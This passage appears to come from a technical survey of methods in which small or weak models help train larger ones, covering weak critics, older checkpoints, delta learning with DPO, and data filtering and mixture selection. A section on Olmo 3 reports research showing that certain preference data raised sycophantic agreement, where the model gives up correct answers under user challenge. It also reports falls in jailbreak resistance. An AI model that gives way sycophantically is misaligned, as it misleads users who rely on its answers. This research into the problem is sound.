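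The clearest improvement was on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Phi-4, a 14B model, went from 61.6% to 72.1% with critiques from a 3.8B model. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B went from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems, with a critic that scored 40.0% on its own.

Jin and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. On GPQA Diamond, critiques raised this from 83.8% to 90.4%. But 16 random guesses among the four options would include the right one 99% of the time, so the increase may only mean that the answers became more varied.

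A critique also gives the strong model a second try, so each revised answer takes two generations. On the AIME problems, eight revised answers included a correct one 85.0% of the time, slightly less than the 86.7% for 16 ordinary answers. On IFEval, revised answers still did better, at 88.1% against 77.8%, but Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique. When they reused critiques that had led the strong model to change a correct answer to a wrong one, 16 revised answers still included a correct one 88.0% of the time. Much of the benefit on IFEval may therefore come from revising, regardless of the critique's content.

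To make the improvement permanent, they trained the strong model to give, without the critique, the same probabilities it would give after seeing it. At its best, the trained model scored 68.7% on IFEval, up from 61.6%, and 42.7% on held-out GPQA questions, up from 38.2%. The GPQA score fell to 39.3% by the last round. Training used only critiques that led to a correct revision, so it required the right answers.

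*Woodpecker Distillation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) inserts a short piece of a weak model's guidance partway through the strong model's reasoning. It then trains on the log-ratio between the strong model's next-token probabilities after guidance that led to a right answer and those after guidance that led to a wrong one. This raised a 4B Qwen model's average on five mathematics tests from 53.4% to 54.8%. When the strong model wrote its own guidance, the average stayed at 53.4%, which suggests that the weak model contributed something different. Checking the answers took 86.4% of the training time.

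### Learning from an older checkpoint

The weak model can also be an earlier version of the student. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers a wrong token's score in proportion to the probability the model gives that token. Once a plausible wrong token has a probability of only 0.02, training does little to reduce it further.

*Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) strengthens that push by mixing in an older checkpoint that still gives the wrong token a substantial probability. The method averages the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine the probabilities, and trains the mixture to produce the correct token. Suppose the current model gives the correct token a probability of 0.98 and the wrong one 0.02, while the older checkpoint gives them 0.6 and 0.4. An equal mixture gives the wrong token about 0.10. The current model receives half of the resulting push, about 0.05 instead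 of the 0.02 it would receive alone. It has to favor the correct token more strongly to compensate for the older checkpoint, which the developer discards after training.

Chen and colleagues also choose training examples by comparing how uncertain the two models are about them. After the same two passes through the data, Qwen3-4B averaged 69.1% on seven mathematics tests with their method, compared with 64.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 66.6% with the best competing method. Qwen3-8B averaged 72.8%, compared with 66.9% and 70.8%. In a separate test on three benchmarks, the average rose from 54.4% to 56.3% with choosing examples alone, 58.2% with mixing alone, and 59.9% with both. These results come from single runs.

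Every training example has a correct solution, so the older checkpoint doesn't replace ground truth. Its mistakes only show where there is more to learn from the correct solutions.

### Alternating reasoning

*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to reason in a way that helps another model. During training, two copies of the small model take turns adding to one chain of reasoning, and the second copy gives the final answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when that answer is correct, while the second copy stays fixed. After training, a large model replaces the second copy, with no additional training.

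The main test used 96 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples. Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, solved at most 78.1% by itself and 81.6% with a partner trained from the smaller Inkling-Small. The difference is about 10 of 288 attempts.

The same partner improved models from other companies by more. Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 points, and Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 in its medium reasoning mode and 5.2 in its full one. Part of these gains may come from the test procedure. Paired models that reached the reasoning limit were stopped and prompted for an answer, whereas a model working alone had to stop reasoning and answer within a single response.

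A smaller experiment shows why the partner needs this special training. Qwen3-4B solved 96.9% of a set of mathematics problems alone. Its score fell to 93.0% with an ordinary 1.7B partner and to 89.8% with one trained through reinforcement learning to solve problems alone. With an Allspark partner it scored 96.1%, so the training avoided most of the harm but brought no gain. On logical reasoning questions, the Allspark partner raised the score from 81.2% to 82.8%, a difference of two questions out of 128.

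### What the methods require and what they save

| Method | Shared vocabulary? | Access to the large model | Correct answers used in training | Small models needed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong search | No | Text only | None in the main tests, which reused models tuned on preferences | Yes |
| RAST | Yes | Probabilities | For the small model | Yes |
| Direct On-Policy Distillation | Yes | Weights | For the small model | No |
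| Weak critics, without training | No | Text only | None | Yes |
| Weak critics, with training | No | Weights | For the large model | No |
| Weak-Driven Learning | Yes, automatically | Weights | For the large model | No |
| Allspark | No | Text, including its reasoning | For the small model | Yes |

Using correct answers only for the small model makes training cheaper, but someone still has to know those answers. For problems whose answers nobody can check, these methods would have to rely on easy-to-hard supervision. Zhou and colleagues' method can start from people's preferences instead of correct answers, and comparisons between a weak model's own answers are another possible starting point.

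The compute saved depends on whether the small teacher has already been trained. Feng and colleagues report that Qwen3-1.7B reached 58.3% after 4 hours on 8 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Another project took at least a week on 32 GPUs, or more than 5,000 GPU-hours, to reach a comparable result with direct reinforcement learning. But the 32 GPU-hours exclude the reinforcement learning that produced the 1.5B teacher. The teacher is almost as large as Qwen3-1.7B, so a developer who had to train it first would probably save little.

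The comparison on R1-Distill-7B includes the small model's training. Reinforcement learning for 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for the 1.5B model and about 320 hours for the 7B model. If both runs used 32 GPUs, the total is 5,120 + 32 = 5,152 GPU-hours with transfer and 10,240 without it, so transfer saves about half the compute. Transfer also gave better scores than direct training in a similar total time, except with the earliest small-model checkpoint.

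Reusing one small training run for several models saves much more. At the same rates, improving five 7B models this way would take about 5,300 GPU-hours instead of 51,200, provided the change from that run suits all five.

Methods that keep the small models running need less training but more computation for every answer. RAST runs two small models beside the large one. Two 14B models nearly double a 32B model's computation per token, while two 1.5B models add about 9% but recover much less of the gain. Allspark has a similar drawback, since a developer has to run both partners. Kimi K2.6 and its partner produced 7.7% fewer tokens than Kimi alone, but Liang and colleagues warn that the extra calls and handovers between models can still make the pair slower and more expensive.

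## Can comparisons between weak answers improve a strong model?

The log-ratio methods in the previous section compare a small model with an earlier version of itself. A developer can also have two different small models answer the same questions and train the student to prefer the better model's answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this can improve even a student whose own answers were already better than both models' answers. Later work found that the student also learns other differences between the two models, including some that nobody meant to teach.

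### Direct preference optimisation

Most of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each answer, it takes the log-ratio between the student's current probability and its probability before training. The loss for a preference pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio for preferred answer − log-ratio for rejected answer))

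The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Take β = 1. Before training, both log-ratios are 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. (Some developers divide each log-ratio by the length of the answer, which reduces a bias towards long answers.)

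The formula doesn't measure how good the preferred answer is. Suppose a student checks its arithmetic in 80% of its solutions, a 3B model in 50% and a 1.5B model in 20%. Fine-tuning the student on the 3B model's solutions would pull it down towards 50%. Suppose we instead pair each 3B solution with a 1.5B solution to the same problem and mark the 3B one as better. If the two models' habits are independent, 40% of pairs will have a check only in the preferred solution (0.5 × 0.8), and 10% only in the rejected one (0.5 × 0.2). Training then rewards checking four times as often as it penalises it, so the student should end up checking more than 80% of the time.

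### Controlled experiments

Geng and colleagues first tested this on an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When the preferences were reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it stayed at about 6. The model learned from the contrast whether to write more or fewer headings, but not when to stop.

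The next test compared whole answers by quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and the researchers trained it to prefer its own answers over those of a smaller 3B Llama model. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning it on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it came without any preferred answers better than those the 8B model could already write.

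A third experiment used a public preference dataset, filtered to leave only answers from models weaker than either student. Training the 8B model to imitate the preferred answers cut its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found a similar pattern with step-by-step reasoning. One pass of fine-tuning on a 7B model's solutions hurt the student, but training it to prefer those solutions over a 3B model's helped.

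### Post-training an 8B model

Tülu 3 is an open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. In its preference stage, GPT-4o judged answers from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B student but used no judge. They took every preferred answer from one small model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in its family. Generating the data with a 3B model took about 6% of the original computation.

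| Preference pairs | Preferred model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best small pair matched the original recipe, but its 3B model was slightly better than the student on average and far better at competition mathematics, scoring 63.1% on MATH against the student's 31.2%. The student's MATH score rose to 42.6%, and some of that gain could be ordinary learning from a better teacher.

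The 1.5B model gives cleaner evidence on grade-school mathematics. It scored 66.2% on GSM8K, about ten points below the student, yet training the student to prefer its answers over the 0.5B model's raised the student's score from 76.0% to 79.8%. Even the 1.5B model outscored the student on MATH, though, so the rise in the overall average isn't purely a weak-to-strong gain.

The team then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Students improved more as the quality gap between the paired models' answers grew, until the gap reached about 0.55 points and the gains levelled off. When the preferred answers came from the 1.5B model, students improved less than expected from the gap, probably because those answers were so much worse than the student's own.

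Two pairings made the student worse: a 72B model wrote the preferred answers, and either a 32B or a 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The student's probabilities for both kinds of answer fell during training, which DPO allows as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good answers because they were paired with slightly better ones.

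### What the theory guarantees

Geng and colleagues proved that the contrast can help in a much simpler setting, where a linear rule sorts random inputs into two classes. Each model has an alignment with the true rule, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. Write s for the student's alignment, c for the better teacher's and r for the worse teacher's. Training can improve the student if:

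(c − r) × (1 − s²) > s × overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing mistakes. It is usually small when inputs have many features, because unrelated mistakes rarely point in similar directions. If the student is right 80% of the time and the randomly chosen teachers are right 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help when inputs have more than 2,000 features. The proof also requires training to stop before the student learns too many of the teachers' errors.

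The theorem explains why the student can improve, but not why it improves so much. The alignments in this example are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. If the three models' mistakes have nothing in common, the student can reach at most about 80.2% accuracy by moving along the difference between the teachers. The gains on Tülu 3 were much larger, so training language models on these pairs must have some effect that the linear model leaves out, such as bringing out abilities the student already had.

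### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used the method in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3* (December 2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, including Geng and Ivison, describe a preference stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. There were too few open reasoning models to build the usual varied pool, so for Olmo 3's reasoning models, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, both with their reasoning written out.

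Imitation had stopped helping by this point. The 7B student had already trained on about 2.3 million examples, many with reasoning from the strong models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. These are its averages on ten benchmarks:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Student before this stage | 70.3 |
| After imitating Qwen3-32B's answers | 64.5 |
| After preferring them to Qwen3-0.6B's | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 |
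| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.1 |

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation hurt because the new answers were worse than the student's earlier training examples. But those answers came from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, which beat the student on all ten benchmarks. The 2.6-point gain therefore shows that a student can learn from a contrast even when the answers are no longer worth copying, but it isn't a case of a weak teacher improving a strong student. The 32B student was closer to its teacher in ability. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems rose from 66.2% to 70.7%, and Qwen3-32B scored 70.9%.

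The gain was largest in mathematics and code, but performance at following explicit instructions got worse. The gain also lasted through later training. In a comparison of single runs, the 7B model scored 71.9 after reinforcement learning alone and 74.1 when the preference stage came first.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the team combined these pairs with others that GPT-4.1 had judged. The first judged pairs brought no improvement, probably because every model in the pool was good and the answers differed too little. The judged pairs became useful once the team included weak models in the pool and always rejected the worst answer. Using both kinds of pair worked better than using either alone.

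### When style gives the answer away

If one model writes every preferred answer, then anything that identifies the model also identifies the preferred answer. In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong such a cue is. Suppose the preferred model uses some stylistic feature in a share p of its answers and the rejected model in a share q. Guessing the preferred answer from that feature alone, and tossing a coin when it doesn't separate the two, succeeds this often:

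accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p − q|

If the two models in the earlier example differed in how often they used bullet points instead of arithmetic checks, again at 50% and 20%, the guess would be right 65% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken the cue. Two models may even use bullet points equally often overall while one uses more in mathematics and the other uses more in chat, so the cue works within each subject. With many models, one that often uses bullet points writes the preferred answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others, so the cue tends to cancel out.

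The cues can be very strong. On grade-school math problems, a simple classifier given only the answers' formatting ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

Curci and colleagues then compared the two ways of building answer pairs on the same prompts. A 1B Olmo 2 model gained 4.80 points on average from the original data, which came from many models and an AI judge. With data from a single pair of models, it lost 0.14 points, averaged over five such pairs. The original data also improved all six of the other models they trained, whereas data from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B made three of them worse and helped the other three less. During training, the models became much better at ranking the single-pair answers correctly without getting better at the benchmarks, as they would if they were learning a shortcut.

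To test whether variety alone would help, the team drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by their benchmark scores instead of judging each answer. Average gains rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one student and from 0.82 to 2.00 for another, but barely changed for a third and fell slightly for a fourth. The first two students gained 3.18 and 3.83 points with the judged data. Variety therefore explains part of the difference, and judging each answer probably explains much of the rest.

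These results show that a developer can't assume a single pair will work for a new student. They don't overturn the Tülu 3 experiment, which also used a fixed pair and did as well as training on judged data. None of the students here was the one Geng and colleagues trained, and Curci and colleagues did not remove the style cues to see whether performance recovered.

### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (August 2026) traced sycophantic agreement, a habit that, unlike a style cue, was not visible in the answers. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?". The sycophantic agreement rate is how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

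For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the rate was 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after the preference stage and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. To find the cause, the researchers repeated the preference stage with different parts of the data:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Full preference data | 31.6% |
| Only Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% |
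| Only GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B (labels swapped) | 0.6% |
| Imitation of the preferred answers | 21.3% |

(The paper also gives the 38.1% figure as 35%.) The delta-learning pairs caused most of the increase, and swapping their labels reversed it. Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. As with the bold headings, the student far exceeded the model whose answers it learned to prefer.

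In a second test, Tülu 3's original preference data lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had the two Qwen3 models write the answers, the rate rose to 27.0%, so the choice of models must matter.

They also trained Olmo on 15 pairings of models from three families. Olmo's sycophancy rate rose with the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred model's rate to the rejected model's, which explained 76% of the variation. Six other training methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy about as much as DPO or more, so changing the loss is unlikely to solve the problem.

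Nobody could have found the habit by reading the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. None showed a model abandoning a right answer. An AI judge found that preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones did. The signal was apparently spread thinly over the whole dataset. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour did not reduce it, while training on 75,000 random delta-learning pairs reproduced nearly all of the increase.

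The measure has limits. When the user's challenge named a particular wrong option, the student already gave in 97.5% of the time before the preference stage, and that rate did not rise afterward. Qwen3-0.6B also gave in to those challenges slightly more often than Qwen3-32B. The smaller model's near-perfect record on the other challenges may mean that it tends to repeat itself. The student may have learned to reconsider whenever challenged, which is useful when its first answer is wrong, but the test included only questions it had answered correctly.

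### Skill and unwanted habits

DPO strengthens whatever consistently distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. This difference is mostly skill when the preferred model is clearly better at the task, its answers are not far below the student's own, and the two models otherwise behave alike. The last condition is hard to meet with a single pair of models. Replacing a 1.5B rejected model with a 0.6B one, or a 3B preferred model with a 32B one, widens the gap in skill but can also widen gaps in length, formatting and readiness to back down.

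Safety behaviour can change in the same way. In the Tülu 3 experiment, the student's average score on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the best small pair. Geng and colleagues point out that the preferred model in that pair, Qwen2.5 3B, was easier to jailbreak than the rejected one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pair, whose preferred model was harder to jailbreak than the rejected one. Tülu 3's original data lowered the score to 79.1, so the shared prompts may be part of the cause.

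Developers can filter out a habit that shows in individual answers. The Olmo 3 team noticed that larger models write longer answers, so in the chat data it limited the difference in length between paired answers to 100 tokens. For a habit like sycophancy, developers would have to either test the two models before generating any pairs and choose models with similar rates of sycophancy, or draw answers from a varied pool and have a judge compare them. Testing costs little compared with training, but it only catches habits that someone thought to test for.

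## Can small models choose the training data for large ones?

A small model can also help train a large one by scoring existing examples instead of writing new ones. The large model then trains on examples selected using these scores. The small model only needs to rank the examples roughly as the large model would, which it can do without being able to solve the tasks. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answers most requests poorly, but its scores can still indicate which of two requests is harder.

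A badly chosen example also does less damage than a wrong label, because it mostly wastes space in the training set. But if the small model always gives low scores to one kind of text, the large model never learns the skills that text would have taught.

### Superfiltering

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (124M), to choose instruction data for LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion. Instruction data consists of requests paired with good answers. The method relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

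perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens each time. The difficulty score compares the answer's perplexity with and without the instruction:

difficulty = perplexity of the answer given the instruction / perplexity of the answer alone

An answer with a perplexity of 10 on its own and 6 after the instruction has a difficulty of 6/10, or 0.6. An instruction to correct the spelling in a sentence already contains most of the answer, so it might lower the perplexity from 10 to 2, for a difficulty of 0.2. Superfiltering keeps the examples with the highest difficulty scores below 1. *T-SHIRT* (2025) explains that at 1 or above, the instruction does not help the model predict the answer.

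To see whether GPT-2 could stand in for a larger model, Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of LLaMA2-7B on three datasets. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were 0.68, 0.79 and 0.80. However, the filter keeps only the top-scoring examples, and the two models' top 5% had just 28%, 24% and 42% of their examples in common. That is well above the 5% expected by chance, but most of GPT-2's choices still differed from the larger model's.

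The models did agree on which kinds of task were difficult. On Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, both gave high scores to requests for stories and essays and low scores to requests to edit or rewrite a sentence.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on 5% of Alpaca, or 2,600 examples, chosen in various ways. GPT-4 compared each resulting model with one trained on all 52,000, using 218 test instructions:

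| How the 5% was chosen | Wins minus losses against training on everything |
|---|---|
| At random | −14 |
| By GPT-2's perplexity alone | −161 |
| By difficulty, GPT-2 (124M) | +29 |
| By difficulty, GPT-2-large (774M) | +36 |
| By difficulty, GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | +14 |
| By difficulty, LLaMA2-7B itself | +66 |

Scoring the data took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 with LLaMA2-7B, so GPT-2 was about 20 times faster, but its selection gave less than half the benefit. When GPT-4 compared the two resulting models directly, the one trained on GPT-2's selection lost 32 more comparisons than it won.

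The random selection did almost as well as the full dataset, so most of Alpaca must have been redundant, and a filter could discard much of it without harm. With LLaMA2-13B as the student, training on the 5% of the data chosen by GPT-2 raised the average on four standard benchmarks from 58.8 to 61.0. With the 7B student, the average rose only from 55.3 to 55.7, and the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 47.0 to 45.2. Human judges preferred the filtered 7B model on 50 of 100 instructions and the unfiltered one on 32. On a version of Alpaca with better answers, written by GPT-4, they were almost evenly split, 49 to 46.

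Some of the gain in GPT-4's comparisons may come from answer length. The filter tends to select requests for stories and essays, which have long answers, and AI judges often rate longer answers higher.

*Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared Superfiltering with a method based on training gradients, using the same datasets and student models. The gradient method did as well or better overall, though Superfiltering did better in some configurations. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2025) used a filter more like the student, selecting data for Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-0.6B on the theory that models from one family rate difficulty more similarly. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) measured difficulty with the model to be trained instead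 of a smaller one. That is probably the better option when the dataset is small enough to make it practical, since LLaMA2-7B did best on data it had selected itself.

### Pruning pretraining data by perplexity

Pretraining datasets are far too large to score with a big model, so the compute saved by using a small one matters more. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a random part of a dataset, measured its perplexity on each remaining document, and discarded half of those documents. They then trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on what was left.

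The small model's ranking alone does not show which half of the data to keep, because text with very low perplexity may be repetitive boilerplate and text with very high perplexity may be garbled. Ankner and colleagues therefore trained larger models on different perplexity ranges and compared their test results. The best choice was the half with the highest perplexity on the Pile, a varied collection with many curated sources, and the middle half on Dolma, which is mostly web pages.

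Training on a well-chosen half of the data raised the 3B model's average score over 33 tasks from 18.6 to 20.7 on the Pile and from 19.2 to 19.8 on Dolma, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. With the pruned Pile, the 3B model reached the final score of the model trained on the unpruned Pile in 1.45 times fewer training steps.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, asked whether this needs a language model at all. Their alternative counts how common each token is in the whole dataset, then discards documents whose mix of common and rare tokens is unusual. They used each filter to choose half of a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma, and trained a 1.5B model on each selection:

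| Filter | Time to filter | Average over five skills | Symbolic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.78 | 13.22 |
| Classifier trained on hand-picked text | 3.6 hours | 7.09 | 11.93 |
| Perplexity under a 137M model | 216 GPU-hours | 8.22 | 7.91 |
| Token frequencies | 0.25 hours | 9.20 | 11.13 |

Perplexity pruning worked, but counting tokens worked better and took about 15 minutes. Much of a small model's contribution to this kind of filtering is apparently spotting malformed text, which takes very little understanding. The models used to compare the two methods were trained briefly and scored close to random guessing on many tasks, so the size of the differences may not hold with longer training.

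The last column shows the loss of diversity. Perplexity pruning raised the average score but cut the score on symbolic problems, which include mathematics and code, by 40%. Ankner and colleagues saw the same pattern on the Pile, where pruning reduced the shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and biomedical articles by at least a factor of three, and the 3B model's symbolic score fell from 4.9 to 2.9.

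Perplexity pruning may work poorly on code because code looks unusual among web pages, not because the code is bad. When Seo and colleagues pruned a dataset made up mostly of code, the 1.5B model's average on symbolic tasks rose from 9.5 to 11.2. Developers could therefore apply perplexity pruning to each source separately, although neither team tested this on a mixed dataset.

A larger reference model also ranks documents better. *When Less is More* (2023) tested reference models from 124M to 52B parameters. Pruning with the largest produced a final model with 2.2% better perplexity than the best result with the smallest.

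### Small test runs for the data mixture

Developers must also decide how much of the training data should come from each source, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. They can train many small models, called proxy models, on different mixtures. They then choose a mixture for the large model based on the small models' test results, rather than on scores the small models give to documents.

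Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe a procedure with three steps:

1. Train a set of 30M models, each on a different mixture. With m sources, about 3 × (m + 1) models are enough.
2. For each test task, fit a formula that predicts a model's result from its mixture.
3. Find the mixture with the best predicted average, while limiting how often any source repeats and how far the mixture moves from the sources' natural proportions.

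For 24 sources, this takes 75 small runs. Each uses 3 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for the 1B target model. If training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, all 75 together use about 7% as much compute as the target run.

Chen and colleagues checked how well the proxies predict by training small and large models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation with the 1B models was 0.90 for 30M-parameter proxies but only 0.73 for 1M-parameter ones. In a longer test, they repeatedly added and revised sources until there were 64. Reusing most of the earlier mixture after each change took 67% fewer proxy runs, and the final mixture beat the natural proportions by 12% on test tasks. A 1B model trained on the best mixture found by reuse also matched the final performance of one trained on the natural proportions in about a third of the training steps.

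### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier is a small model that rates documents, but it usually learns how to rate them from a larger model. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes the common method. A large model such as Llama-3-70B follows written criteria to rate a sample of documents from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model learns to reproduce those ratings and then rates the entire dataset, because using the large model for that would cost too much.

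This is ordinary distillation from a strong model to a weak one. The small model is faster, but its ratings can be no better informed than the large model's criteria. The ratings can also come from people. *GneissWeb* (2025) combined a classifier trained partly on documents that a language model had rated with another trained partly on posts that Reddit users had rated highly.

The method does improve training data. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) tested small classifiers of educational quality in 13 European languages. Models trained on the text they selected did better on multilingual benchmarks than models trained on text filtered by hand-written rules. The test models had little training, so the comparison between them is more informative than their scores. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, the classifier trained on hand-picked text lowered the symbolic score by about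 a tenth, much less than perplexity pruning did.

It is less clear that these classifiers recognise quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filtering improved benchmark scores without making the data more like the high-quality examples the classifier learned from. The gains came from removing text that resembled the low-quality examples. In some cases, a model trained on the filtered data did better than one trained on the high-quality examples themselves.

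Style can mislead a classifier, just as it can mislead a student trained on preference pairs. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* reports that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass the filter. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers may also discard high-quality writing in dialects and colloquial language, which biases the data and makes it less diverse.

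### Do small and large models rank data alike?

Every method that relies on a small model's results or perplexities assumes that a larger model would rank the data similarly. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, calls this assumption "rank invariance" when applied to data mixtures. *Domain2Vec* (2025) provides some good evidence for it. The paper mixed two sources in different proportions and found that the ranking of the mixtures hardly changed between an 83M model and a 1.6B one, as long as both were evaluated on the same validation text. Different validation texts gave very different rankings.

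The assumption is weaker when developers care about several things at once. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) compared 55 mixtures. Models with 70M parameters predicted the mixtures' ranking well for a single kind of web text, but much less accurately for three combined measures, so the researchers used 280M models instead.

Dataset rankings can change while model size stays the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, tested 23 ways of preparing pretraining data. A slight increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, reversed the ranking of two versions of one web dataset. Dataset rankings from small models trained at the usual learning rates had a rank correlation below 0.75 with those from a larger GPT-2 model whose settings were tuned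 separately for each dataset.

Training the small models at much lower learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92. Wang and colleagues argue that the results of small training steps mostly reflect how closely the data matches the test text, while large steps add effects that depend on the training settings. Their largest models had only about a billion parameters, so the method still needs testing at the sizes developers care about.

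Short test runs can also mislead because scarce data repeats more often in a long run. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text and plans a run of 8 billion tokens, with 20% of them from that text. The model will train on the text 16 times. In a test run one sixteenth as long, with the same mixture, the model trains on it only once, so the test doesn't show the harm from heavy repetition. The developer can fix this by using only one sixteenth of the excellent text in the test, so that it also repeats 16 times.

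Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the difference with a 1.17B model trained on Wikipedia articles and web pages. When the test runs were all one sixteenth as long as the full run, the predicted share of web pages was wrong by 85 percentage points without the correction and by 10 with it. The model was the same size in the test and full runs, so the error came entirely from the length of training. With a 30M model, however, the correction made the prediction from the shortest runs worse.

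Even with these problems fixed, the best mixture can depend on model size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained small, medium and large models on one mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The improvement from small to large was 2.4 times the improvement from small to medium on mathematics, and 4.3 times on knowledge. Additional capacity therefore helped more with some data than with other data.

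To solve this, they included model size in the formula that predicts a mixture's results. They fitted the formula on models with up to 7 billion parameters and applied it to one with 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion are active for any token. Compared with earlier methods, it improved benchmark performance by up to 3% and halved the resources needed for the search. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that a mixture adjusted for a 700-million-parameter model worked better on that model than the best mixture for a 200-million-parameter one.

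A mixture can be useful without being the best possible, though. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture found with an 8B model beat a hand-tuned one when used unchanged on a 16B model. Developers can get some warning that a result won't carry over by testing candidate mixtures on models of two small sizes. If the ranking of the leading candidates changes between the two sizes, there is little reason to trust it for a model many times larger.

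### What these methods owe to weak-to-strong supervision

Most of this work developed separately from research on weak-to-strong supervision. *Superfiltering* credits a 2020 paper by Coleman and co-authors with using small proxy models to select data for larger classifiers. *When Less is More* appeared in September 2023, three months before Burns and colleagues published their experiments. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) traces the use of proxy models to choose data mixtures to DoReMi, a 2023 method, and its successors.

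Ankner and colleagues started from a premise close to that of Burns and colleagues, that the next models will be larger than any that exist. But they used it to justify a filter that needs little compute, and their paper does not cite the weak-to-strong experiments. Quality classifiers have even less in common with weak-to-strong supervision, since they are typically trained on judgements from a strong model or from people.

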